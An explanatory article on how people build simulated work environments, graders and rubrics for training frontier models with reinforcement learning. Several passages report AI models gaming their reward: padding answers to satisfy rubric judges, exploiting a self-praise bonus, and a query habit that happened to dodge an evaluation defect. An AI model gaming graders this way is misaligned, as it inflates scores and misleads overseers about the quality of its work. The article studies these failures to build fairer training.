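# Human-built simulated work environments for training frontier AI models, and their limits as tasks grow more complex

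## What a simulated work environment is and how a model learns from it

A simulated work environment is a software copy of part of a workplace, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet program or a company's customer records. An AI model attempts tasks in it, and a program scores the results. AI laboratories use these environments to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, and the laboratory then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make behaviour that scored well more likely. People design many of the tasks by hand. They look for work that a model does badly, build a task around it and write the check that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

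The method now runs at a large scale. The developer Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week campaign in which its model made more than 100 million attempts, or about 40 finished attempts every second. Reflection selected just under a million tasks from a pool of several million. Each task has the same few parts, which a single software bug can illustrate.

### A repository with a bug

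Suppose a company keeps its invoicing program in a repository, a folder of source code with a record of every past change. A customer complains that refunds ignore discounts. The repository contains 200 tests, small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the correct answer. The bug causes 3 of the tests to fail, and the other 197 pass.

The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine their results. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, define it in roughly this way. In the invoicing case, the actions are reading files, editing them and running commands, and the surroundings are an operating system, the installed libraries and the repository. Builders often ship all this as a container, a sealed package of software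 that starts in the same state every time.

A task adds an instruction ("refunds ignore discounts, fix this"), a starting state (the repository before the bug was fixed) and a grader that automatically scores the attempt. A coding environment often holds just one task, so some builders use one word for both the environment and the task. However, a single copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

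The grader in this example runs all 200 tests. The 3 failing ones must now pass, and the 197 others must still pass. Engineers call the two groups fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. The larger group matters because a model could "fix" refunds by switching off discounts everywhere, which would break other parts of the program. For its own repository tasks, Reflection also applies the model's code changes to a separate copy of the environment before running the tests, so that nothing else the model altered on its machine can affect the result. It deletes the later history of the repository so that the model can't copy the real fix from it.

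A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a rollout on a software task as a sequence of file inspections, code edits, shell commands and test runs. The model might open the refund code, write a short script that reproduces the complaint, change two lines, rerun some tests and submit. In Reflection's run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes and roughly 2% took more than an hour.

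Office tasks have the same structure but are checked using different evidence. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, describes a general scheme in which the model receives a task and a starting workspace, then acts, and a verification step inspects the final workspace, the finished product and the record of actions. For a messaging task on a simulated phone, the check looks for the required text in the phone's message database. For a pivot table in a replica of a spreadsheet program, it compares the table with a reference solution. When no fixed test can judge the result, another language model may grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

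### One training step

The most widely documented method of using scores to train a model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Reflection uses a variant of it. One training step on the invoicing task goes as follows.

The laboratory starts many copies of the environment, say 64, and runs the same model in each. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the 64 rollouts diverge. Some go to the wrong file, some repair the refund but break an invoice total, and a few get it right. The grader gives 1 to a rollout that passes every test and 0 to any other. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

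advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of the 64 pass. The mean score is 2/64, or about 0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.174. Each passing rollout gets (1 − 0.031) / 0.174, or about +5.6, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.031) / 0.174, or about −0.18. The 2 large positive numbers and 62 small negative ones add up to zero.

| Rollouts that pass, of 64 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
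|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | +5.6 | −0.18 |
| 16 | +1.7 | −0.58 |
| 32 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 62 | +0.18 | −5.6 |
| 64 | 0 | none |

Finally, the laboratory updates the weights. Each token the model wrote in a passing rollout becomes slightly more probable in the same context, and each token in a failing rollout becomes slightly less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Two mechanisms keep the model from changing too abruptly. GRPO ignores any further gain once a token's probability has moved past a set limit, and a penalty term discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The laboratory then starts the next batch of tasks.

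Older methods needed a separate network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead. This saves memory and computing power, but it means each attempt is judged only against its group, so laboratories often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek sampled 64 attempts per question in its original experiment.

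Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. The training procedure in *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), which teaches a model to find the relevant code in a repository, only subtracts the mean. With this method, each of the 2 passes would get +0.97 and each failure −0.03, while a pass in a group where half the rollouts succeed would get +0.5. The rarer success would count about twice as much as the more common one, compared with nearly six times as much when dividing by the standard deviation.

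In the top and bottom rows of the table, where all 64 rollouts fail or all 64 pass, the laboratory pays for the rollouts but the model learns nothing from them. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the weights do not change, however close some of the failed attempts came. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that addresses this by sampling more prompts than it needs and discarding those the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The same problem is why people who build tasks worry so much about choosing the right difficulty.

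A model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with identical scores, but scores can differ even when every rollout passes. Reflection subtracts a small penalty for length, so such a group can still push its model towards shorter solutions, though the model learns nothing more about how to fix the bug.

The training signal is also coarse. The grader doesn't provide the correct fix, and in the simple form of GRPO each rollout gets a single number that applies equally to every token in it. If a rollout spends 40 minutes in the wrong files before finding the bug, those useless steps get +5.6 too. Over many groups, useless steps should appear in failures as often as in passes, so their effects should roughly cancel out, but this takes a lot of rollouts. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* describes a method intended to give a more precise signal. It restores the repository to its state at a chosen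 step, takes a different action there and has the grader score the outcome. With a small, 14-billion-parameter model, the method scored 5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repository bugs, for the same training time.

Long tasks make it hard to sample, score and update in strict order. In about a fifth of Reflection's training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. Waiting for the slowest rollout would leave expensive chips idle, so Reflection updates the weights while other rollouts are still running. A long rollout can therefore begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

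### Evaluation and example solutions

The same environments serve two other purposes. One is evaluation, in which the laboratory freezes the model's weights, runs it on the task and records its pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. SWE-bench, Xu and colleagues' example of checking by program, runs tests on a repository that the model has modified, as in the invoicing case. A pass rate means little if the model has practised on the test items. Reflection therefore checks its training and evaluation tasks for shared seven-character strings and removes close matches, though it acknowledges that this can miss paraphrases.

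The other purpose is to produce example solutions for supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce a given text token by token. The laboratory runs a model in the environment, keeps the rollouts that pass and trains on those, which is called rejection sampling. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) cites SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks, as an early case of training a software model this way. DeepSeek did the same with its reasoning model R1 between two rounds of RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the resulting set at about 800,000 items, including other kinds of example. Before RL, Reflection briefly gives its model supervised training on filtered rollouts from an earlier version, mostly to settle the format of answers and tool calls. Laboratories also keep old rollouts and use them in earlier stages of training for later models, according to *RL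 Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

Supervised training demands less of the environment than RL does. It needs only one good rollout, which a person can check if the grader is unreliable. RL needs a model that produces both good and bad attempts, and a grader that reliably tells them apart. However, supervised training makes no use of the failed attempts. RL is still the main use of environments by a wide margin. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber those for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. A founder said that laboratories behind the frontier lean more towards supervised training because large RL systems are hard to build.

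### From labelled data to simulated offices

For years people contributed to training mostly by labelling data. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) describes contractors who did narrow, repetitive annotation, often for a few dollars an hour. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil founded Mechanize, which builds training environments, so they have an interest in calling that era finished. Chatbot training added preference ratings. People compared pairs of answers, the laboratory trained a reward model to predict which answer they would prefer, and RL then pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The chatbot typically had no tools or workplace to act in, and the score was only a learned guess at what people like. DeepSeek still used reward models for general helpfulness in the last stage of training R1, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps,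 because with more steps R1 risked learning to exploit them.

Mathematics and code allowed a firmer check, since a program can compare a final answer with the right one or run code against test cases. In September 2024 OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by large-scale RL to reason at length before answering. It averaged 74% on a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI spent more computing power on RL. OpenAI did not publish its training method, but DeepSeek published one of its own four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without worked human solutions, running GRPO for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. Its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

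Training on code repositories came next. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), another survey, lists DeepSWE, which was rewarded only for a verified fix, and Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained across 20,000 environments running in parallel. Simulations of office work also date from 2025. Announcing Mechanize that April, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) promised to simulate "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including interruptions and work with no clear criteria for success. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel described copies of food-delivery websites, Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Some were connected, so a model halfway through a coding task might get a chat message asking for a different feature. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected the most growth in coding and in enterprise workflows such as filing expense reports, updating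 customer records and making slides from a brief.

### The bet on breadth

Nobody can simulate every job, so the laboratories' spending on environments makes most sense if practice in many of them teaches a model a general skill at working. A model trained on invoicing bugs, expense reports and a few hundred thousand other tasks would then also get better at work that no one has simulated.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state this bet most clearly in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, using an analogy with the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers tuned models separately for each narrow task. Training on a wide range of text then produced one model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples. They argue that RL is still at the earlier stage, where developers train on narrow tasks and the resulting abilities "generalize poorly". They expect training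 across thousands of diverse environments to change that. By their estimate, DeepSeek-R1 practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, or some six years of human work at five minutes each, and an RL run as expensive as the main text-training of a frontier model would need something like 10,000 years' worth. They admit the figure is rough, and it comes from people who sell environments. The analogy also leaves out an important difference, which is that the text for GPT-3 already existed, while people or software must make each environment and its grader.

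Reflection followed the same logic when it chose tasks that covered many formats, programming languages, tools and topics, with the stated aim of making the model general. A laboratory that hopes to sell a model for office work in general relies on transfer, the improvement of a model at work that differs from its training tasks. A company with one product can train for that product instead. Cursor, which makes a code editor, attributes the results in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) to keeping the training environments as close as possible to the coding work that the model will do for customers.

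## How a person turns a model's failure into a training task

Training a model across many kinds of work requires many tasks. Mechanize, whose founders argue for such broad training, wrote an unusually detailed description of how a person makes one. The description was meant to recruit engineers, so the company has a reason to make the job look good, but it is specific about what goes wrong.

At Mechanize, one engineer is responsible for a task from the first idea to the last repair, which typically takes about a week. The idea and a first version of the grader are usually easy. Most of the time goes to quality assurance, in which the engineer runs frontier models on the task, works out why they failed, and corrects the grader until its results are fair and repeatable.

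### Starting from a failure

The engineer begins with something that current models do badly. In Mechanize's *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded staff discussion, chief technology officer Ege Erdil recommends starting from frustrations in one's own work with a model. He distrusts ideas based on guesses about what other people might want. The failure also has to be on a task close to the limit of the model's abilities. A language model can't pick up a microphone, so it would score zero every time on a task that required this. In *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, a sales page, Scale, another supplier, likewise advertises datasets that each target one measurable weakness.

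Finding such failures takes more ingenuity than it used to. According to Erdil, about a year before the discussion, a builder could often create a useful task by taking a requested change from a public code repository and using the project's own tests as the grader. This worked because models still often made mistakes in following exact instructions, which they now follow well. The most common mistake new engineers at Mechanize make is underestimating coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct code over many steps. The company advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder. It also prefers tasks with several sources of difficulty. For example, a model might have to track down a subtle display fault while getting the facts it needs from a simulated colleague.

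One failure on Mechanize's list occurs when a model adds a feature to an application that exists in several languages. The model sometimes writes the English text directly into the page instead of putting it in the application's translation files, so customers who have chosen German see English text.

### Writing the task

Suppose an engineer builds a task around that failure by writing an instruction to add a page where customers can change their delivery address. She leaves out any mention of translation, because including it would remove the difficulty. A manager would probably leave it out too, since every existing page takes its text from the translation files and a careful engineer would notice.

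She then prepares the starting state, which is the code before the new page exists, the translation files and a database with a few invented customers. It must contain everything the model needs to find out. Erdil warns that a builder can also provide too much, such as hints that make the task trivial or permissions that let the model tamper with the environment. If the environment includes a copied application, the copy has to work. A researcher at an AI laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that builders tend to have an AI model throw together a buggy website, and that this has left the field with many useless environments.

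The grader can start with fixed tests. One saves a new address through the page and looks for it in the database. Another switches the application to German and searches the page for English text. However, a test that opens the page needs its URL, so the engineer must specify the URL in the instruction. Mechanize describes this as the general drawback of fixed tests, which are reliable but force the builder to prescribe too much. To check qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the new code follows the project's conventions, its engineers add a rubric for a model judge, which is more flexible but less consistent.

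### Reading the transcripts

Next, the engineer runs frontier models on the task many times and reads the transcripts. A transcript is the full record of a rollout, including what the model read, wrote and ran. Mechanize expects every task to come with a detailed explanation, based on many transcripts, of why frontier models fail at it. The explanation should show that the model fails because it lacks a capability, not because the task designer made a mistake.

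The company hopes to find certain kinds of failure. For example, a model puts English text into a multilingual application, or loads code libraries inside individual functions when the rest of the project loads them at the top of each file. It adds routes through which other programs can reach the application, but doesn't update their documentation. Or it makes a crucial design decision without consulting the people concerned, who would not have approved it.

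Other failures show that the task is flawed. In one of Mechanize's examples, the grader looked for a specific parameter name in a web request, but nothing available to the model gave that name. In another, the model was told to push its finished work to the main branch, the primary version of the code. It made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there. The grader checked only the original repository, found no change and gave a score of zero.

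The engineer's instruction left out the translation files, just as the instruction in Mechanize's example left out the parameter name. The cases differ in whether the model could have found the missing information, and a transcript often shows this. If the model opened three existing pages, saw that they all used translation files and still wrote English directly into its own page, it lacked a skill that the task can train. If it searched the code for a parameter name, found none and made one up, more skill would not have helped.

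Erdil says in the Mechanize discussion that he has seen transcripts much like this. His example is a test that finds a text box by a label hidden in the page's code. The model writes that it was not given the label, searches for it without success and makes a reasonable guess. An engineer can fix such a task by making the grader accept any label, or by putting the label somewhere a careful worker would look.

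Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* offers a rule for spotting these problems early. Two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and they should be able to pass the task themselves. The article cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, which showed that a model could fail because the instruction asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests expected it in one particular place.

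Reading the transcript doesn't always settle whether the model did something wrong. If a model pushes to the main branch without permission, some users will object, while others would have been annoyed to be asked. Erdil argues that a task that always penalises this would make the model worse for users who just want it to get on with the work. The engineer can also easily miss an ambiguous instruction in her own task, because she knows what she meant. She can test whether a grader can be cheated by asking a model to cheat, but she has no equally quick way to find ambiguities. Erdil's best suggestion is to have the task reviewed by a colleague who is already skilled at finding them.

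The engineer also has to verify the model's own complaints about a task. The UK's AI Security Institute found that several agents gave up on difficult tasks at a high rate, and that about 30% of their messages amounted to saying they lacked the information to solve the task. Such a message could mean that the task is broken or that the model quits too easily, so the engineer has to check whether the information was there.

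Successful attempts can also mislead. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic compared two models on a data-analysis evaluation and found that the newer one scored nine points higher. The transcripts showed that the newer model habitually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the software running the evaluation. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. In a training task, the same defect would have rewarded the model for limiting rows.

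Mercor, a company that hires professionals to build tasks, makes a similar check. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that Mercor does ten runs with the model it wants to improve, scores the results, and has software and people confirm that the scores match the goal. After each repair to the grader, the builder needs more rollouts to see whether it works, which is slow when tasks are long. Mechanize's engineers sometimes start a second task while they wait.

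### An expense report in full

Office tasks raise the same problems. An invented example, the filing of an expense report, shows how a builder might set one up.

The environment is a copy of an accounting application, with the web pages employees use and a database behind them. The model receives this instruction: "Priya Nair was in Chicago from 3 to 5 March. Her receipts are in the Chicago folder. File her expense report under our travel policy and submit it for approval."

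The folder contains a hotel bill for $412.00, a $38.50 receipt for the taxi from the airport, a $41.00 receipt for the taxi back, and a dinner bill for $96.00. It also contains a second copy of the $38.50 receipt, because the taxi company also emailed one. The travel policy limits dinner reimbursement to $75. The database holds 40 reports from other employees. The builder sets the application's clock to 9 March because the application rejects receipts older than 60 days, and every attempt would otherwise start failing in May.

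She designed the task because she had seen models claim duplicate receipts twice and overlook company policies. A model that makes both mistakes here will claim $626.00. The correct total is $566.50. Her grader has four tests:

| Database test | Mistakes it catches |
|---|---|
| Priya has exactly one new report, with the status "submitted" | Leaving the report as a draft, or filing it twice |
| The report has four lines, for $412.00, $38.50, $41.00 and $75.00 | Claiming the same taxi twice, or the full cost of dinner |
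| Each line has the expected category and a receipt | Listing the hotel as a meal, or leaving out a receipt |
| The 40 existing reports are the same as before | Changing or deleting other people's records |

All four tests check the database rather than the model's account of what it did. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has made a booking but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

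The builder then files the report herself and runs the tests on the result. Anthropic recommends a reference solution like this because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grader can pass a correct answer. It doesn't prove that the grader is fair, because the builder's report naturally matches the tests she wrote.

Two honest attempts could still fail. In one, the model files the taxis under "Local travel". The builder used "Ground transport", which the application also offers, and the policy doesn't specify which to choose. The third test therefore rejects a report that an accountant would accept. In the other, the model enters the dinner as two lines, $75 to be reimbursed and $21 as a personal expense, which the application allows. Priya would receive the correct $566.50, but the report would fail the second test because it has five lines and the test requires four.

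The builder can fix the first problem by accepting either category, or by adding a rule about taxis to the travel policy. For the second, she can have the test add up the reimbursable amount for each receipt, however many lines the model used.

These errors can also make a task look harder than it is. Suppose that 4 of 64 rollouts passed before the repairs. Of the 60 that failed, 41 claimed the taxi twice or the whole dinner, 12 were correct except for the taxi category, and 7 were correct except for splitting the dinner. The 6% pass rate would suggest a difficult and useful task. Once the grader accepts the 19 good reports, the pass rate rises to 36%.

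### Choosing the difficulty

Because identical scores teach the model nothing, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of around 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If each rollout has the same chance p of passing, independently of the others, the chance that a group of n rollouts contains at least one success is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

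If a model's pass rate on a task is 2%, the chance that at least one of 64 rollouts passes is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 6%.

| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 rollouts | At least one success in 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 3% | 86% | 98% |

A laboratory could run more rollouts on the harder tasks, but the running time grows quickly. At a pass rate of 0.1%, it would need about 1,300 rollouts for the same 73% chance of at least one success. If each took 12 minutes, the median in Reflection's training run, a single task would require about 260 hours of running time.

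A set of attempts with no successes is also hard to interpret, because the task may be impossible or only very hard. A task with a true pass rate of 4.6% will still produce 64 straight failures about one time in 20. Anthropic's engineers write that when a frontier model never passes in many attempts, the task is usually broken. One founder told Barber and Denain that a pass rate of zero is acceptable only if another person has solved the task "blind", without seeing the answer. In the expense example, a blind solver might well have chosen "Local travel" and exposed the unfair test.

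Foody describes a somewhat easier target than the 2–3% minimum. He told a Sequoia Capital audience that the ideal task is one where the model fails on a single attempt but succeeds once or twice in 16, a pass rate of about 6–12%.

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a laboratory might drop a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. The model can still learn from the task at that rate under GRPO, because a group of 64 attempts will almost certainly contain both passes and failures, with an advantage of about +0.65 for each pass and −1.5 for each failure. But there is less left to gain, and the laboratory could spend the same computing power on a harder task.

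The right difficulty also changes during training. The same interviewee described a mixture in which the model starts with a pass rate of 0% on some tasks, 5% on some and 30% on others. As the model improves, it begins to solve some of the tasks it failed at first. A builder therefore has to set the difficulty for a model that the laboratory is still training, often without access to it. She can test the task on released models, but the unreleased one may solve it much more easily.

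### What coding agents do and what people still do

Coding agents already do much of the work of making a task. Mechanize tells applicants that they will write little code themselves because people are too slow at it. Engineers direct agents to implement features, write tests and analyse the transcripts of other agents' attempts. The company is also automating parts of its quality assurance.

At Mercor, professionals outline a realistic project and use models to help fill in the documents and messages. For one legal environment, lawyers described a case from their experience and listed the emails and files it should contain. An AI assistant also helps them examine rollouts to see where the model went wrong.

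Agents can also build whole websites. Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome's AI agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person defines a scenario, one agent writes the specification, another writes the site and others check it. For an online shop, the specification might include a basket that keeps its contents and a checkout with several steps. Google uses these sites mainly to test whether its browser agents resist attacks. The system therefore shows that agents can build the setting for a task, but not that they can choose a useful training task or grade it fairly. At least one environment company wants to automate more of the process. On the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, it advertises for engineers to build agent systems that create coding environments and check their quality.

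People still choose which failure to target and decide whether the grader is fair. Foody says that a model writing a rubric for its own mistakes might get half the criteria wrong, which is too unreliable for training. Erdil argues in the Mechanize discussion that models don't know which tasks are hard or useful, or what information another model can fairly be expected to have. Both men run companies that sell human judgement, and Foody's figure is a rough estimate given in conversation. Their argument is also weaker when a strong model makes tasks for a weaker one, as Foody acknowledges.

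The skills builders need follow from this division of work. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and expert prompting matter more than machine-learning skills for creating tasks. A researcher thought that a very heavy user of coding agents might be better than an AI researcher at finding what models can't do. Mechanize's job advertisement *Software Engineer* offers a base salary of $350,000 and requires no previous AI experience. Applicants should be able to program in Python, predict where a model will take shortcuts, and tell a real weakness in the model from a fault in the grader.

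When hiring software engineers, Mechanize looks for people who notice when an agent's solution is incomplete or works only by accident, and who can explain what made a problem difficult. According to the company's *How we interview software engineers*, candidates have three hours to build a web application, preferably with AI tools, and then spend an hour answering an engineer's questions about the code. Earlier versions of the interview gave more weight to quick technical recall.

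## Grading work that fixed tests cannot settle

The expense report had one correct total, so a program could check for it in a database. Much office work has no single value to check for. If a manager asks for a memo comparing two courier companies, a good memo might open with the recommendation or build up to it, and it might give the costs in a table or in a sentence. A test that looks for a table headed "Costs" would reject a memo with the same figures in its second paragraph. The builder can avoid this by asking for the table and its heading in the instruction, but then the model no longer has to work out how to present the costs, which may be the skill the builder wanted to train.

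Tests for code can also be too lenient. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions will pass a project's tests, but some are better designed than others. If the tests only run the program, they give all these solutions the same score, and the model learns nothing about design.

A builder can keep the instruction short by stating the conventions elsewhere. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a set of 101 tasks in which a model builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. Finance firms differ on matters such as whether to show costs as negative numbers, so every model gets a short file of "house standards" like those a firm gives its staff. These standards still allow many layouts. For example, a unit such as "$ thousands" may be one, two or three cells away from the number it describes. Fixed rules therefore check only 20 of the 129 criteria, including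 whether the calculated answers are right. A model judge marks the other 109, such as whether the row labels are clear.

Fixed tests are more consistent than model judges, as Mechanize notes, but they can still be wrong. *Back to Basics* (2026) compared programmed checks with a model judge on 3,689 attempts at web-browsing tasks, and a person then reviewed some of the disagreements. The person usually agreed with the grader that had accepted the attempt. This happened in 34 of the 36 cases where only the judge had accepted it and 19 of the 24 where only the programmed check had.

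### From a rubric to a score

Rubric grading starts with an expert writing down what good work must contain and must avoid. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, solving the task and writing the rubric. A second expert in the same occupation then reviewed it.

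The expert then splits the criteria into items a judge can answer yes or no. For example, "Gives the right costs and explains the difference" becomes two items, because a judge might otherwise accept a memo that does only one. The MKA rubrics average 71 items per task.

The model judge then receives the instruction, the finished work and the rubric, and marks each item, giving a reason. The MKA judge is not given the files the model worked from. Each rubric item includes the expected value, so the judge can check the work without solving the task again.

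Finally, a program combines the marks. In the simplest formula, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each item has a weight:

score = sum of the weights of the items passed / sum of all the weights

In the courier memo example, suppose Swift costs $41,000 a year and Northline $38,500, but only Swift delivers on Saturdays, which the company needs. Memo A gets the facts right but is two pages long and puts its recommendation at the end. Memo B is short and clear but gets one of the costs wrong.

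| Item | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the yearly costs as $41,000 and $38,500 | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends Swift because of Saturday deliveries | 5 | yes | yes |
| Mentions Swift's cancellation fee | 3 | yes | yes |
| Puts the recommendation in the first paragraph | 1 | no | yes |
| Fits on one page | 1 | no | yes |
| **Score with equal weights** | | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
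| **Score with the weights shown** | | 13/15 = 0.87 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Memo B scores higher if every item counts equally, but Memo A scores higher with the expert's weights. The memos differ only on the costs and the two layout items, so A scores higher whenever the costs count for more than the layout items combined. If these two memos made up a whole GRPO group, the higher-scoring memo would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so the weights would decide which memo the model learns to imitate.

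Partial credit also lets the model learn from a group of imperfect memos, since some will still score higher than others.

The weights may matter less over thousands of tasks than they do in this example. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, against 37.2% with the labels. In their most successful method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10, which replaced the formula. This avoids setting weights by hand but makes the score harder to explain.

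### How often judges agree with experts

OpenAI tested a model judge on whole pieces of work in its GDPval benchmark, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval*. Experts compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average. OpenAI then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same choice. A preference for the model's work counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and the agreement between two verdicts is:

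agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

The grader's choices matched the experts' 65.7% of the time on average, about five points below the 70.8% rate at which the experts matched one another. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Matching the experts is a low standard for work like this, because they often disagree about which piece is better.

Singh and colleagues report much higher figures. For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently marked one piece of work without knowing which model had produced it. The judge marked each piece three times. It agreed with the experts on 96.2% of marks, and the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%. The sample included only items weighted 3 or more, and the researchers removed some redundant passing items to balance passes and failures.

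A GDPval grader has to decide which of two reports is better overall, while an MKA grader might only have to decide whether a report contains a particular figure. The expert who wrote the MKA rubric has already decided what matters. High agreement on its items therefore shows that people and judges read the rubric the same way, but another expert might have written a different one.

Phrasing an item as a yes-or-no question doesn't guarantee that graders will agree either. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) measured agreement among two to four people marking students' answers to economics tasks, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Alpha was 0.68 for one formal yes-or-no item but only 0.17 for a yes-or-no item about argumentation. For coherence, scored from 0 to 3, it was 0.30. A builder could raise agreement by dropping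 such items, but the rubric would then no longer assess whether the memo makes a sound argument.

Reported agreement also depends on which human verdict counts as correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

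### What training against a rubric does

Gunjal and colleagues at the data supplier Scale tested rubrics as a training signal in medicine and science. Scale had an interest in the result. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on about 20,000 questions in each field. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them.

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on a judge's overall ratings without a rubric. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the advantage was up to 7%. In a smaller experiment on medical conversations, training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Much of the benefit therefore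 came from telling the judge what a correct answer looks like. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%.

One weakness of the main comparison is that GPT-4o-mini both scored the training answers and marked the HealthBench results. A model that had learned to appeal to this judge would score higher on both, even if its answers were no better. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice gain, since those questions have fixed answers.

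Later work at Scale showed that the concern was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the same small model with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the marks. On medical questions with the weaker judge, all three agreed in rejecting 39% of the model's newly earned credit early in training and 65% by the end. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and HealthBench scores kept rising.

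The judges' most common mistake, in about a third of the cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part item. Splitting items is meant to prevent this.

Training with a better judge still left problems because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three frontier models to compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The models picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the medical rubrics, but picked the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

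The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. A longer answer has more chances to include them, and few items penalised padding or false claims. In the courier example, a model could earn the three points for the cancellation fee by listing every fee in both contracts. The evidence is limited because models gave the final verdicts and each training run happened only once. However, model judges often favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is more convincing than a preference for longer ones would have been.

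A model judge can reward longer answers even without a rubric that encourages length. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with a GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than those from models trained partly on fixed rules.

A confident tone can also mislead a judge. To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added a flaw to the scoring. One judge applied the rubric normally, and a second gave a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A small model trained without the bonus improved from 42.8% to 47.4% on HealthBench. When the same model was trained with a bonus for self-praise, its score fell from 42.8% to 36.1%.

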